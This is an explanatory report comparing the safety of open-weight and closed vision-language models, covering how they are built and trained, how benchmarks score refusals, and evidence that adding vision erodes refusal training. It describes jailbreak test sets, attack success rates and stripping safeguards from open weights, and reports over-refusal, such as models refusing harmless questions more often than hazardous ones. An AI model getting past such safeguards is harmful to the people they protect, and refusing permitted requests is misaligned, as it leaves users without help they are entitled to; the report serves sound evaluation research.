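# Safety gaps between open-weight and closed multimodal models and what explains them

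## How open-weight and closed vision-language models are built and served

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to read documents, describe photographs, solve problems from diagrams and operate computers. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. Other developers keep their models closed, which means they keep the weights private and offer access only through their own app or programming interface.

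Developers of both open-weight and closed vision-language models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers check the result by sending harmful prompts and counting the harmful answers. Open-weight models often do worse on these tests. The cause could be how developers add vision to a language model, limited safety training afterwards, the filters that surround a closed model, or the smaller size of many open models. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what the models consist of and exactly what each test evaluates.

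### The parts of a vision-language model

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that describe its patches. A connecting layer converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted image and the user's question together and generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

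*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, which shows the design in its simplest form by connecting an existing image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the language model was Vicuna, an openly available chat model. A single matrix, W, connects the two. It converts the encoder's output, Z, into H = W · Z, and each vector in H has the same length as the language model's word vectors.

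Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL family uses the same basic design with larger components. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, and extra connectors that feed features from three depths of the vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The default encoder has 400 million parameters, while the flagship model has 235 billion in total, 22 billion of them active for any one token. The language model therefore accounts for nearly all of the flagship's parameters, and it is also the component that has to refuse requests.

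*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same process in the older Qwen2.5-VL, where the vectors for image patches enter the language model's context just as the vectors for words do. The model doesn't have to convert the picture into text first. A filter that checks only the typed prompt therefore can't detect harmful content in the picture, and a language model that learned to refuse from written examples has to recognise harmful requests in a form absent from those examples.

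### Training, stage by stage

Developers first pretrain the language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and separately train the encoder on images paired with captions. They then join the two. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues did this with 595,000 image-caption pairs, training only the matrix W and leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. The Qwen team also began by training only the connecting layer, on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual material, followed by a final 100 billion tokens of very long inputs.

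A newly joined model can caption a picture but does not reliably do what a user asks about it, so developers next train it on examples of instructions and good answers, a stage called visual instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues had few such examples, so they generated 158,000 with a text-only version of GPT-4, which worked from image captions and object coordinates. The set held 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises. Qwen3-VL's equivalent had about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only.

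In LLaVA's second training stage, Liu and colleagues updated the language model's weights along with W. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes LLaVA and its relatives as encoders attached to frozen language models, but for LLaVA that is true only of the first stage. If the language model already had safety training, the second stage can disrupt it, which is the basis for suspecting that adding vision weakens safety.

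LLaVA's training ended there, but current models also go through preference training and reinforcement learning. In preference training, people or another model compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. One common method, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes answers like those more likely. The score may come from a rule, such as checking whether a sum is correct, or from a judge model.

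The order of training stages varies between models, and so does the meaning of "preference". The Qwen team puts preference training inside its final reinforcement learning stage, where the stated targets for open-ended questions are helpfulness, factual accuracy and appropriate style, but not refusing harmful requests. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, from a public Swiss project, went through instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then direct preference optimization. The smaller of its two models had a further round based on a published charter of values. So readers can't tell from "preference alignment" on a model card whether anyone trained the model to be safe, with or without images.

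### Models that see images from the start

Vision-language models can be built by late fusion, which adds vision to an already trained language model, or by early fusion, which mixes images and text from the start of training. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compared the two on models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. With a fixed amount of data, early fusion better preserved performance on text, while late fusion gave better results on images.

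The reason is concentration. Late fusion packs the same image data into a shorter stretch of training, so images crowd out text while it lasts. Liew and colleagues fitted the resulting rise in text prediction error with a formula whose long-run ceiling is

B · kR / (kR + 1 − R),

where R is the share of image-and-text data in the added training, and B and k are constants estimated from the runs. For training on captioned images they found B = 0.741 and k = 0.105. With half the mixture made up of captioned images the ceiling is about 0.07, and at 80% it is about 0.22, three times as high. At 100% the model's text ability collapsed and the formula no longer held. The text penalty stayed about the same as models grew, while late fusion's advantage on images shrank roughly with the square root of model size, which favours early fusion for large models. These are prediction errors on ordinary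 documents in fairly small models, though. They show that adding vision can cost a language model something, but whether refusals go the same way needs its own test.

Developers often describe models as "natively multimodal", which can refer to when they add vision or to how they connect it to the language model. These are separate choices. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video, yet the model still has a vision encoder. Apertus 1.5 has no encoder running inside the language model, because a separate program first turns each image into codes from a fixed vocabulary, but Xu and colleagues added those codes after the model had finished its text training. The timing probably matters more for safety, because a model that gains vision later may already have learned refusals that the new training can disturb.

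### Open-weight, open-source and closed

*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines a release as open-weight when the developer makes the core parameters public. "Open-source" in its stricter sense usually also requires the training data and code. Xu and colleagues require the weights, data, code, recipes and the values that guided the model's behaviour. *Molmo 3*, a vision-language family from the non-profit institute Ai2, comes with weights, data and code.

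People often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 under a license that Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as having limited commercial terms. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, called it a top "open source" choice for safety, although it is an open-weight model. The difference matters when explaining a bad safety score, because a researcher with the training data can look for safety examples and count them, while a researcher with only the weights can only test the model's behaviour and guess at the cause.

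The main closed vision-language families in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The Qwen team compared its flagship with these three in 2025, and all three now have newer versions. There are more open-weight options, including Molmo 3, Apertus 1.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Google's Gemma 4.

Google and Meta each offer both open-weight and closed models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. A company can also offer much the same model both ways. Meta launched a version of Muse Spark in August 2026 and published weights building on it two months later. The published version had extra safety training to make it, in PyTorch's words, "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". This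 suggests that Meta accepts that a downloaded model's safety has to come from its weights.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a user attaches a photograph and asks, "How do I open this without anyone noticing?" The question is harmless if the photograph shows a biscuit tin, but it is a request for help with a burglary if the photograph shows a neighbour's front door.

In the front-door example, suppose first that the user has downloaded an open-weight model. A program such as llama.cpp or vLLM loads the weights on the user's own machine, the encoder and connecting layer turn the photograph into tokens, and the language model starts to write. The model may refuse if it has been trained to recognise this sort of request, but there is no other safeguard. The user also controls the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), can reword the question as often as they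 like, and keeps the only log, if there is one. Hardware is an obstacle to running the largest models, but a shrinking one. Meta says that the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end desktop computers.

Now send the same photograph and question to a closed service. A typical service handles them in something like this order:

1. The request arrives with an account attached to it.
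2. A guard model, which is a separate classifier for harmful content, screens the text and perhaps the image.
3. The main model answers, under a system prompt that the developer wrote.
4. Another screen checks the answer and can block it or cut it short.
5. The service logs the exchange, and after repeated attempts the developer may restrict or close the account.

Services differ in which of these steps they use, and how well the filters work is a separate question. But the person at home used only the model, while the customer of the service used a larger system that included the model.

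The usual safety comparison between closed and open-weight models is uneven because a closed service's score reflects both the model's training and whatever filters are active. An outsider often cannot tell which of them stopped a given request. A poorly trained model behind a strict filter could score as well as a carefully trained model with no filter. Most tests count single answers, so they barely measure the effects of logging and action against accounts. The developer can also change a closed service between tests, while a downloaded model file stays the same.

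Third-party hosting is an in-between case. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI host Muse Spark Open on their own servers and can add filters. A hosted copy's score measures the bare model only if the host has added nothing.

### How tests score safety

Four measures come up often. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The safe rate is the share of test prompts that get a refusal or a harmless answer, so higher is safer. The refusal rate counts only refusals. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and researchers measure it on a separate set of harmless prompts.

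Here are two invented models, each facing 200 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that look suspicious:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: refusals | 120 | 40 |
| Harmful prompts: other harmless answers | 30 | 140 |
| Harmful prompts: harmful answers | 50 | 20 |
| Refusal rate | 60% | 20% |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 10% |
| Safe rate | 75% | 90% |
| Over-refusal rate | 12% | 2% |

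Model B has the lower attack success rate and the higher safe rate, yet it refuses far less often. It may be steering users towards safe advice, or it may be misreading the photographs and giving irrelevant answers. If it is misreading them, a better vision encoder could make its safety score worse. The attack success rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't measure usefulness, since a model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

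If all the prompts in a set are harmful and the same judge sorts every answer, the safe rate is 100% minus the attack success rate. But some tests use people as judges, many use a model, and cruder ones search for phrases such as "I can't help". If an answer opens with an apology and then gives the instructions anyway, a phrase search would count it as a refusal, while a careful judge would count it as harmful. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for comparing two models, even when the scores have the same name.

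### The default gap and the modification gap

People who say open models are less safe may mean either of two things. The default gap is the difference in safety scores between closed and open-weight models as released. The modification gap is the difference between an open-weight model as released and the same model after someone removes its safeguards.

Suppose a closed service has an attack success rate of 5% and Model A, an open-weight model, has 25%. The default gap is 20 percentage points. If someone then alters Model A's weights until it answers 90% of harmful prompts, the modification gap is 65 points. The default gap matters most for ordinary users and for businesses that install a model without modifying it, while the modification gap matters for anyone willing to do the work of altering one. That work relies on the same access that makes open weights attractive to developers. Meta,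 for example, points developers to a training library for adapting Muse Spark Open to their own needs.

Better safety training can shrink the default gap without changing what a determined person can get the model to do. If Model A's developer cut its attack success rate to 5%, the default gap in this example would disappear. But unless the new training also made the safeguards harder to remove, the altered model would still answer 90% of harmful prompts, and the modification gap would grow to 85 points.

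## How large the measured gap is

In recent safety tests with images, closed models score about 5 to 10 percentage points better than open-weight models on average. Individual models in the same tests differ by 30 points or more, and the strongest open-weight family, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, does about as well as most of the closed models. The measured gap therefore depends heavily on which open-weight models the researchers chose. It also depends on which model graded the answers and whether a refusal earns credit on its own.

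### A small gap on text and a wider one with images

The most direct comparison comes from *DeepSight* (February 2026), by Zhang, Guo and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory. They tested 14 language models on text and 13 vision-language models on prompts that combine images and text, then averaged the safe rates over several benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Closed average | Open-weight average | Gap |
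|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7262 | 0.7162 | 1.0 point |
| Images and text | 0.6000 | 0.5450 | 5.5 points |

Zhang and colleagues give the text gap as "1.4%", which is a relative figure because the difference of 0.0100 is about 1.4% of either average. In relative terms, the gap with images is about 10%. In points, the gap is 1.0 with text and 5.5 with images, or five and a half times as large. Comparing "1.4%" with "5.5 points" mixes the two measures and makes the increase look only fourfold.

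With images, closed models led in all six risk categories Zhang and colleagues tracked. The lead was smallest on data security, which includes privacy.

The two rows compare different sets of open-weight models, so the wider gap with images doesn't by itself show that adding vision hurts open-weight models more than closed ones. Both rows include the same five closed models, but Google's Gemma 3 is the only open-weight model in both. The text row includes DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, which don't take images, and the image row has models such as Kimi-VL and InternVL3.5 instead. Some of the widening may come from that substitution. The closed models' average also fell, by 12.6 points, so either the image tests are harder, or closed models are also weaker with images, or both.

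The scores of individual open-weight and closed vision-language models overlap a great deal. The open-weight Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 share the top tier, at 0.65 to 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both closed, come next, at 0.58 to 0.61. The open-weight Gemma 3 and ByteDance's closed Doubao Seed are in the third tier, at 0.47 to 0.53. Llama 4 Scout and Kimi-VL, both open-weight, are in the bottom tier, where the lowest score is 0.38.

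From top to bottom, that is a range of 33 points, six times the gap between the averages. A range of 33 points across 13 models implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. With five closed models and eight open-weight ones, the standard error of the difference between the averages is then about

10 × √(1/5 + 1/8) ≈ 5.7 points,

which is as large as the gap itself. This is a rough estimate, but it means that DeepSight's image tests can't establish on their own that closed models are generally safer. Leaving out just Llama 4 Scout and Kimi-VL would shrink the gap to somewhere between zero and three points.

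### Qwen3-VL against four closed models

For someone choosing a single model, how the best open-weight model compares with its closed rivals matters as well as the average gap. In January 2026, a team led from Fudan University gave five vision-language models the same tests (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*). Qwen3-VL was the only open-weight model among them.

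The team used two kinds of test. Four benchmarks, with 4,852 prompts in total, contain harmful requests that don't try to trick the model. They cover memes that imply something harmful, dangers that appear only when the model combines several images, harmless pictures and questions that become dangerous when paired, and a broad range of other harms. Three further sets, with 8,138 prompts, contain ready-made jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Scores are the percentage of responses that were safe, with each benchmark counting equally.

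| Model | Release | Benchmarks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 92.14 | 97.24 |
| Qwen3-VL | Open-weight | 83.32 | 78.89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 82.53 | 75.44 |
| Doubao 1.8 | Closed | 72.04 | 58.68 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 67.97 | 68.34 |

The average for the four closed models on the benchmarks is

(92.14 + 82.53 + 72.04 + 67.97) / 4 = 78.67,

and under attack it is

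(97.24 + 75.44 + 58.68 + 68.34) / 4 = 74.93.

Qwen3-VL beats the first average by 4.7 points and the second by 4.0, so the default gap is negative by this measure. But GPT-5.2 beats Qwen3-VL by 8.8 points on the benchmarks and by 18.4 under attack. An organisation therefore gives up safety if it chooses Qwen3-VL over GPT-5.2, but gains some if it would otherwise use Doubao or Grok.

Qwen3-VL's second place over Gemini 3 Pro depends on counting every benchmark equally, even though the smallest has 167 prompts and the largest has 3,785. Qwen3-VL's best score, 98.17%, came on the smallest, SIUO, which tests harmless pictures and questions that become dangerous in combination. When every prompt counts equally, Gemini leads Qwen3-VL by about 81.5% to 80.0%, but Qwen3-VL still beats the average of the four closed models by just under 4 points.

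The attack results also vary by test. VLJailbreakBench contains image-and-text prompts that other AI models refined through repeated exchanges. GPT-5.2 responded safely to 98.54% of them, compared with 61.61% for Gemini 3 Pro, 60.57% for Qwen3-VL and 41.72% for Doubao. The range was much narrower on the older MM-SafetyBench, from 78.75% to 94.84%.

All three attack sets use fixed prompts, so they can't measure how a model holds up against someone who changes approach after each refusal. GPT-5.2 and Grok even scored higher on them than on the ordinary benchmarks. Ma and colleagues used 30 attack methods, some of which adapt over several turns, in their text-only tests. Qwen3-VL's safe rate against these attacks was 33.42%, about 10 points below the closed average of 43.31%. It was also slightly behind on ordinary text benchmarks, at 80.19% against 82.09%.

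Qwen3-VL did worse relative to closed models on text than with images, the reverse of the pattern in DeepSight. The comparison included only one open-weight model, so the result is better evidence about Qwen3-VL than about open-weight models generally. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a broad range of attacks on 20 models in *OpenRT* and found closed and open-weight models comparably vulnerable.

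### Which open-weight models go into the average

The gap was much larger in tests of models from 2024. Across 23 kinds of harm, closed vision-language models had attack success rates about 26 percentage points lower on average than open-weight ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.7% of prompts, and ShareGPT4V, the worst open-weight model, to 38.8%. But Microsoft's small Phi models, also open-weight, averaged 2.45%, lower than GPT-4o's 3.4%.

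Newer comparisons also mix openness with other differences between models. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) covers models that both read and generate images. Google's Gemini answered safely 87.17% of the time, compared with 67.91% for Tar-7B, the best open-weight model that could do all the same tasks. That 19-point gap is between a small open model and one of the largest commercial systems. Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that reads images but doesn't generate them, scored 92.63% on the tasks it could attempt. Because those tasks differ, its score isn't directly comparable with Gemini's, but it suggests that being open-weight is a poor explanation for Tar-7B's result.

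Shi, Lyu and colleagues made the most detailed recent comparison in *MME-Safety* (September 2026). They built 3,801 image-question pairs that vary in how openly the image and the text each reveal a harmful purpose. The pairs range from those where both make the purpose obvious to those where each looks innocent and only the combination is harmful. The researchers tested 17 model configurations, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two.

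They combined several measures into an overall score. The published results match a simple average of three numbers:

- the share of answers that address what the user asked;
- the share of prompts that the model refuses;
- 100 minus the harmful rate multiplied by the average severity of the harmful answers.

For Qwen3-VL's 235-billion-parameter model without step-by-step reasoning, the third number is 100 − 11.31 × 0.606 = 93.15. The overall score is (84.24 + 77.95 + 93.15) / 3 = 85.11.

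The Qwen model had the second-highest score, behind Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, at 86.24. It also had the lowest harmful rate of all 17 entries, at 11.31%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 11.87%. At the other end, the open-weight DeepSeek-VL2 gave harmful answers to 55.62% of the prompts and scored 54.75 overall.

By Shi and colleagues' labels, the seven closed entries average 79.8 and the ten open-weight entries 72.9, a gap of 6.8 points. But they wrongly label Kimi-VL-A3B, a small model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as closed. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) classes it as open-weight, and its authors ran their open-weight models on their own hardware.

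Correcting the label makes a noticeable difference, because Kimi-VL scored only 66.33:

| | Closed | Open-weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, original labels | 79.8 | 72.9 | 6.8 points |
| Overall score, Kimi-VL moved | 82.0 | 72.3 | 9.7 points |
| Harmful rate, original labels | 21.1% | 27.8% | 6.7 points |
| Harmful rate, Kimi-VL moved | 18.5% | 28.6% | 10.1 points |

One small model had made the gap look about three points smaller. That a single model can have this much effect is a reason to distrust small differences between averages in general, but here correcting for it favours closed models.

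The corrected open-weight average still combines two different groups. The four Qwen3-VL entries average 81.0, one point below the closed models, while the other seven entries average 67.3, nearly 15 points below. Those seven include older models such as DeepSeek-VL2 and InternVL2.5, and some have as few as 8 billion parameters, so age and size may account for part of the shortfall. Reasoning may also matter, since the reasoning version of Llama 3.2 scores 23 points lower than the other entry based on that model.

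Samples that include a wide range of models tend to produce the largest reported gaps. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on text-only tasks and reported a median violation rate of 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Both groups included models of many sizes and ages. A median across such a mix is useful for someone who might pick any open-weight model at random, but less useful for predicting how a current, large one will behave.

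### A judge from the same developer

Ma and colleagues graded nearly all the models' answers with Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, which also developed Qwen3-VL. This could favour Qwen3-VL. If Alibaba used the same ideas about safety to train both models, Qwen3Guard might pass borderline answers from Qwen3-VL that another judge would fail.

Four of the five text benchmarks used Qwen3Guard as the judge model. On those four, Qwen3-VL averaged 89.0%, one point behind GPT-5.2 and ahead of the other three models. The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias with a fixed answer key, so it needs no judge model. Qwen3-VL scored lowest on it, at 45%.

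That contrast may partly reflect what BBQ tests, since a model can reliably refuse dangerous requests and still choose a stereotyped answer to a question about two people. Ma and colleagues also used another Qwen model to remove easy prompts from three of the text benchmarks, including BBQ. If related models struggle with the same prompts, this filtering would have left questions that were unusually hard for Qwen3-VL.

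Their text attacks provide a better check, because Ma and colleagues graded some measures with Qwen3Guard and others with each attack method's original judge. The models ranked in essentially the same order either way. Qwen3-VL came fourth of five under Qwen3Guard and no better than fourth under the other judges, so Qwen3Guard did not move it up the ranking on those prompts, although it could still have done so on the image tests.

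Qwen3-VL also scored near the top in Shi and colleagues' study, which names GPT-4o, from rival developer OpenAI, as a judge whose biases could affect the scores. Taken together, the evidence makes it unlikely that judge bias toward Qwen3-VL explains all of its strong performance. Such bias could easily explain its 0.8-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the image benchmarks, and perhaps some of its 4- to 5-point lead over the average for closed models.

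The gap is hard to measure because the same model can get very different scores in different tests. Ma and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro safe on 90.38% of MM-SafetyBench and 95.06% of SIUO. Shi and colleagues started from those two benchmarks, removed prompts whose danger was unclear, and added many new ones. In their test, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers 34.42% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 92.14% on the benchmarks in the Fudan-led report and at most 71% in DeepSight, although both test suites included SIUO.

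These differences are larger than most estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models. They come from some mix of prompt selection, model settings and grading rules, and readers can't tell from the published averages how much each contributes. Comparing a closed model's score from one paper with an open-weight model's score from another could therefore produce a gap of almost any size, in either direction.

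### Refusing more often

Refusals count as safe, so closed models may score safer mostly by refusing more. If so, it matters what they refuse and how harmful their other answers are.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, examined this in a text-only test of dangerous scientific requests. They wrote 2,400 hazardous questions across 12 disciplines, plus 600 harmless ones that reuse the same alarming vocabulary for purposes such as detection or emergency response. They then scored each answer to a hazardous question with the formula

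S = H × R × (E + N) / 8.

H is the severity of the danger, from 1 to 5. R is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it refuses, so a refusal always scores zero. E is how usable the instructions are, and N is how much they add to what a person could easily find elsewhere, each from 1 to 4. For a question of severity 4, a fairly usable answer (E = 3) that adds a little new information (N = 2) would score 4 × 1 × (3 + 2)/8 = 2.5.

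Li and colleagues applied this to 11 closed and 8 open-weight language models. The figures below for harmless questions are averages calculated from their per-model results.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm score, all hazardous questions | 0.936 | 1.414 |
| Refusals of hazardous questions | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Average harm score of the answers given | 2.491 | 2.626 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 32.8% | 23.9% |

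Open-weight models had a harm score about 50% higher than closed models across all hazardous questions, but about 5% higher when refusals were excluded. So closed models were safer mainly because they refused more often, and the answers they gave were almost as harmful. A filter in front of a closed model could produce this pattern by blocking some requests without making the other answers less harmful.

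Closed models refused 14 percentage points more of the hazardous questions than open-weight models did, but also 9 points more of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a larger share of the harmless questions (74.8%) than of the hazardous ones (54.5%).

Models that refuse more often don't always give less harmful answers. GPT-5.4 refused 18.8% of hazardous questions, yet its answers were the least harmful of all 19 models, with an average harm score of 1.783. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 81.4%, but the answers it did give were the most harmful, at 3.424. GPT-5.4 seems to answer many questions in a vaguer or safer way, and those answers would count as failures if safety were measured by refusal rate. Li and colleagues conclude that the open/closed distinction is "a poor predictor of safety".

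This study also used a judge from Qwen's developer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was itself one of the 19 models tested. In a check covering 173 questions, the judge's agreement with human experts was fairly good, at 0.754 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.848. This makes it less likely that the judge misread answers on a large scale, but it doesn't rule out some bias towards Qwen models.

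SciHazard's results may not carry over to images, because a model must first recognise what a picture contains. In MME-Safety, however, entries that refused more often tended to have lower harmful rates. Across the 17 entries, the rank correlation between refusal rate and harmful rate was −0.97, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. The overall score also gives direct credit for refusing, so a model that redirected every user to safe advice without ever refusing could score no more than about 67 out of 100.

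### Over-refusal with images

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) test over-refusal with images. They rendered each of 1,200 harmful instructions as text inside a picture and made a harmless counterpart for each one. The typed request was always "Describe the image." A model can describe such a picture without carrying out the instruction in it, so Ren and colleagues count an outright refusal as over-refusal. The best response would describe the picture and warn about its contents.

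The test covered 18 models, nine closed and nine open-weight. This split counts Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus as closed because the company offers it only as a service. On average, closed models refused to describe the harmful pictures 22% of the time, and open-weight models 23%.

The average refusal rates of closed and open-weight models differed by only about one point, but rates varied widely within each group. Among closed models, they ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI. Among open-weight models, they ranged from 2.8% for Mistral's Pixtral to 70.3% for Llama 4 Scout. On pictures with harmless text, Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7% of the time, while every other model refused less than 2% of the time.

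At least on this task, the results don't suggest that closed models are safer with images because they refuse more harmless requests. But the test is narrow, with a single request and typed text rather than photographs of real situations. Its models also predate those in the Fudan-led report. Some refusals were misreadings. GPT-4.1, for example, sometimes tried to follow the instruction inside the picture instead of describing the picture.

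Even when models didn't refuse, their responses weren't necessarily good. Most answered without a warning. GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate of describing the picture while also giving a warning, at only 12.9%.

In DeepSight, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, the two models that ranked safest with images, were too quick to refuse requests about harmless pictures with socially sensitive content. Some of their lead may therefore reflect a general reluctance to discuss such pictures rather than better recognition of danger.

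In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) built a benchmark to tell these apart. It has 1,181 scenarios with images and text, and 2,452 altered versions that change the details responsible for the danger. Models must also point to the evidence behind their decisions. In the earlier example of opening something without anyone noticing, a model that understands the risk should help with the biscuit tin and refuse with the neighbour's front door, while refusing both would not show that it understood either photograph.

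### Differences between developers

MME-Safety gives enough detail to estimate how much of the variation in overall safety scores is associated with release type and with developer. Whether a model is open-weight or closed accounts for about 25% of the variation when Kimi-VL is correctly labelled (13% with the original labels). Which of the nine developers made the model accounts for about 77%.

The second figure is inflated because five of the developers have only one entry each, and grouping by developer fits those five scores exactly. A standard correction for the number of groups reduces the shares to about 20% for release type and 54% for developer. The two shares overlap because each developer in this test has only open-weight or only closed entries. Seventeen entries are too few for precise percentages, but the developer clearly matters more than the release type.

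The four closed models in the Fudan-led report also vary widely, with scores spanning 24 points on the image benchmarks and 39 points under attack. Those ranges are several times as large as any difference between the closed and open-weight averages in DeepSight or MME-Safety.

Comparing an open-weight and a closed model from the same developer would separate the two influences better, but few tests allow it, and those that do give mixed results. On SciHazard's text questions, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.6-Plus has an average harm score of 0.636, and the largest Alibaba open-weight model tested has 0.669. That difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the 0.48 between all closed and all open-weight models. In DeepSight's image tests, Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 5 points higher than its open-weight Gemma 3, and perhaps as much as 14. Gemma 3 is also smaller and older than Gemini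 3 Flash, so even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of releasing the weights.

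## How adding vision weakens a language model's safety training

A language model that refuses a harmful text request may comply after a developer adds vision. One reason is that training on images changes the weights that produced the refusals. Another is that an image in the prompt moves the model's internal state away from the states in which it learned to refuse. Some requests are also harmful only when the image and text are combined, and text safety training never covered these.

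Retraining to add vision and simply including a picture with a request each made the open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 much less safe. Many current models show little of either effect when the request is plainly worded. Models still have trouble with harm they have to find in the picture, and closed models aren't clearly better at this.

### Retraining makes the model answer more of everything

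LLaVA's developers updated the language model's weights while teaching it to answer questions about images. To measure how such training affects refusals, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared three chat models with the vision-language models built from them. All the models received the same written prompts and no images, so any difference must come from the changed weights.

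One of their tests was XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as asking how to "shoot" a photo. They counted a prompt as answered if the response contained none of the refusal phrases on their list.

| Model | Unsafe prompts answered | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-7B, built on it | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-7B, harmful training items removed | 22.5% | 83.1% |
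| Vicuna-13B | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-13B, built on it | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-13B, harmful training items removed | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on it | 16.5% | 88.8% |

LLaVA-7B answered 34 more unsafe prompts and 43 more safe ones than Vicuna-7B. The gap between the answer rates for safe and unsafe prompts barely changed, from 64.5 to 64.7 percentage points, and it grew in the other two pairs of models. By this crude measure, the retrained models still distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones. They were more likely to answer both, as one would expect from training data made up almost entirely of questions with helpful answers.

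Some of LLaVA's training data was itself harmful. Language models had written much of it, and when Zong and colleagues checked it with a guard model, they found 247 flagged items, including explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religious groups and jailbreak prompts. Training on the full dataset had raised the share of unsafe prompts answered by 17 percentage points in the 7B model and 4.5 points in the 13B model. Retraining without the flagged items reduced those increases by 4 and 3.5 points. The 13B result is uncertain because 3.5 points on 200 prompts is only seven answers. Removing the items made a larger difference with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. With LoRA, the 7B model answered 31.0% of unsafe prompts when the flagged items were included and 21.5% when they were removed.

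Stricter filtering doesn't solve the problem either. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, screened the text and images in LLaVA's training data and used the rest to add vision to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate on written prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so this model too became more likely to answer prompts in general. Its other language abilities stayed about the same, whereas LLaVA-7B had lost 6.5 points on Zong and colleagues' language tests.

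Lee and colleagues also looked for where the damage occurs. Earlier research had tied refusals in this kind of model to layers 6 to 14 of its 32. They compared the model's internal states before and after visual training, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, and found a similarity of only about 0.5 in those layers. The layers above had changed even more, so this alone is weak evidence that the damage is concentrated there. They got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they froze some layers during training. Freezing layers 6 to 14 preserved part of the model's safety on text, and more of it than freezing other layers did. But it gave only modest protection against harmful prompts with images.

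Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) describe the loss as forgetting in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*. They treat responding properly to harmful prompts as a skill a model can lose when further training doesn't exercise it. They compared three vision-language models with their underlying language models and labelled all 1,800 responses by hand. The vision-language model gave more harmful answers in every pair. LLaVA-13B's rate of harmful answers was 6 points higher than Vicuna-13B's on direct questions and 27.5 points higher when a jailbreak prompt came first.

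Pantazopoulos and colleagues used only 40 questions and four jailbreak prompts, and they didn't test the proposed forgetting explanation. They also gave the vision-language models an image with every prompt, even if it was blank, so their comparison can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of including an image.

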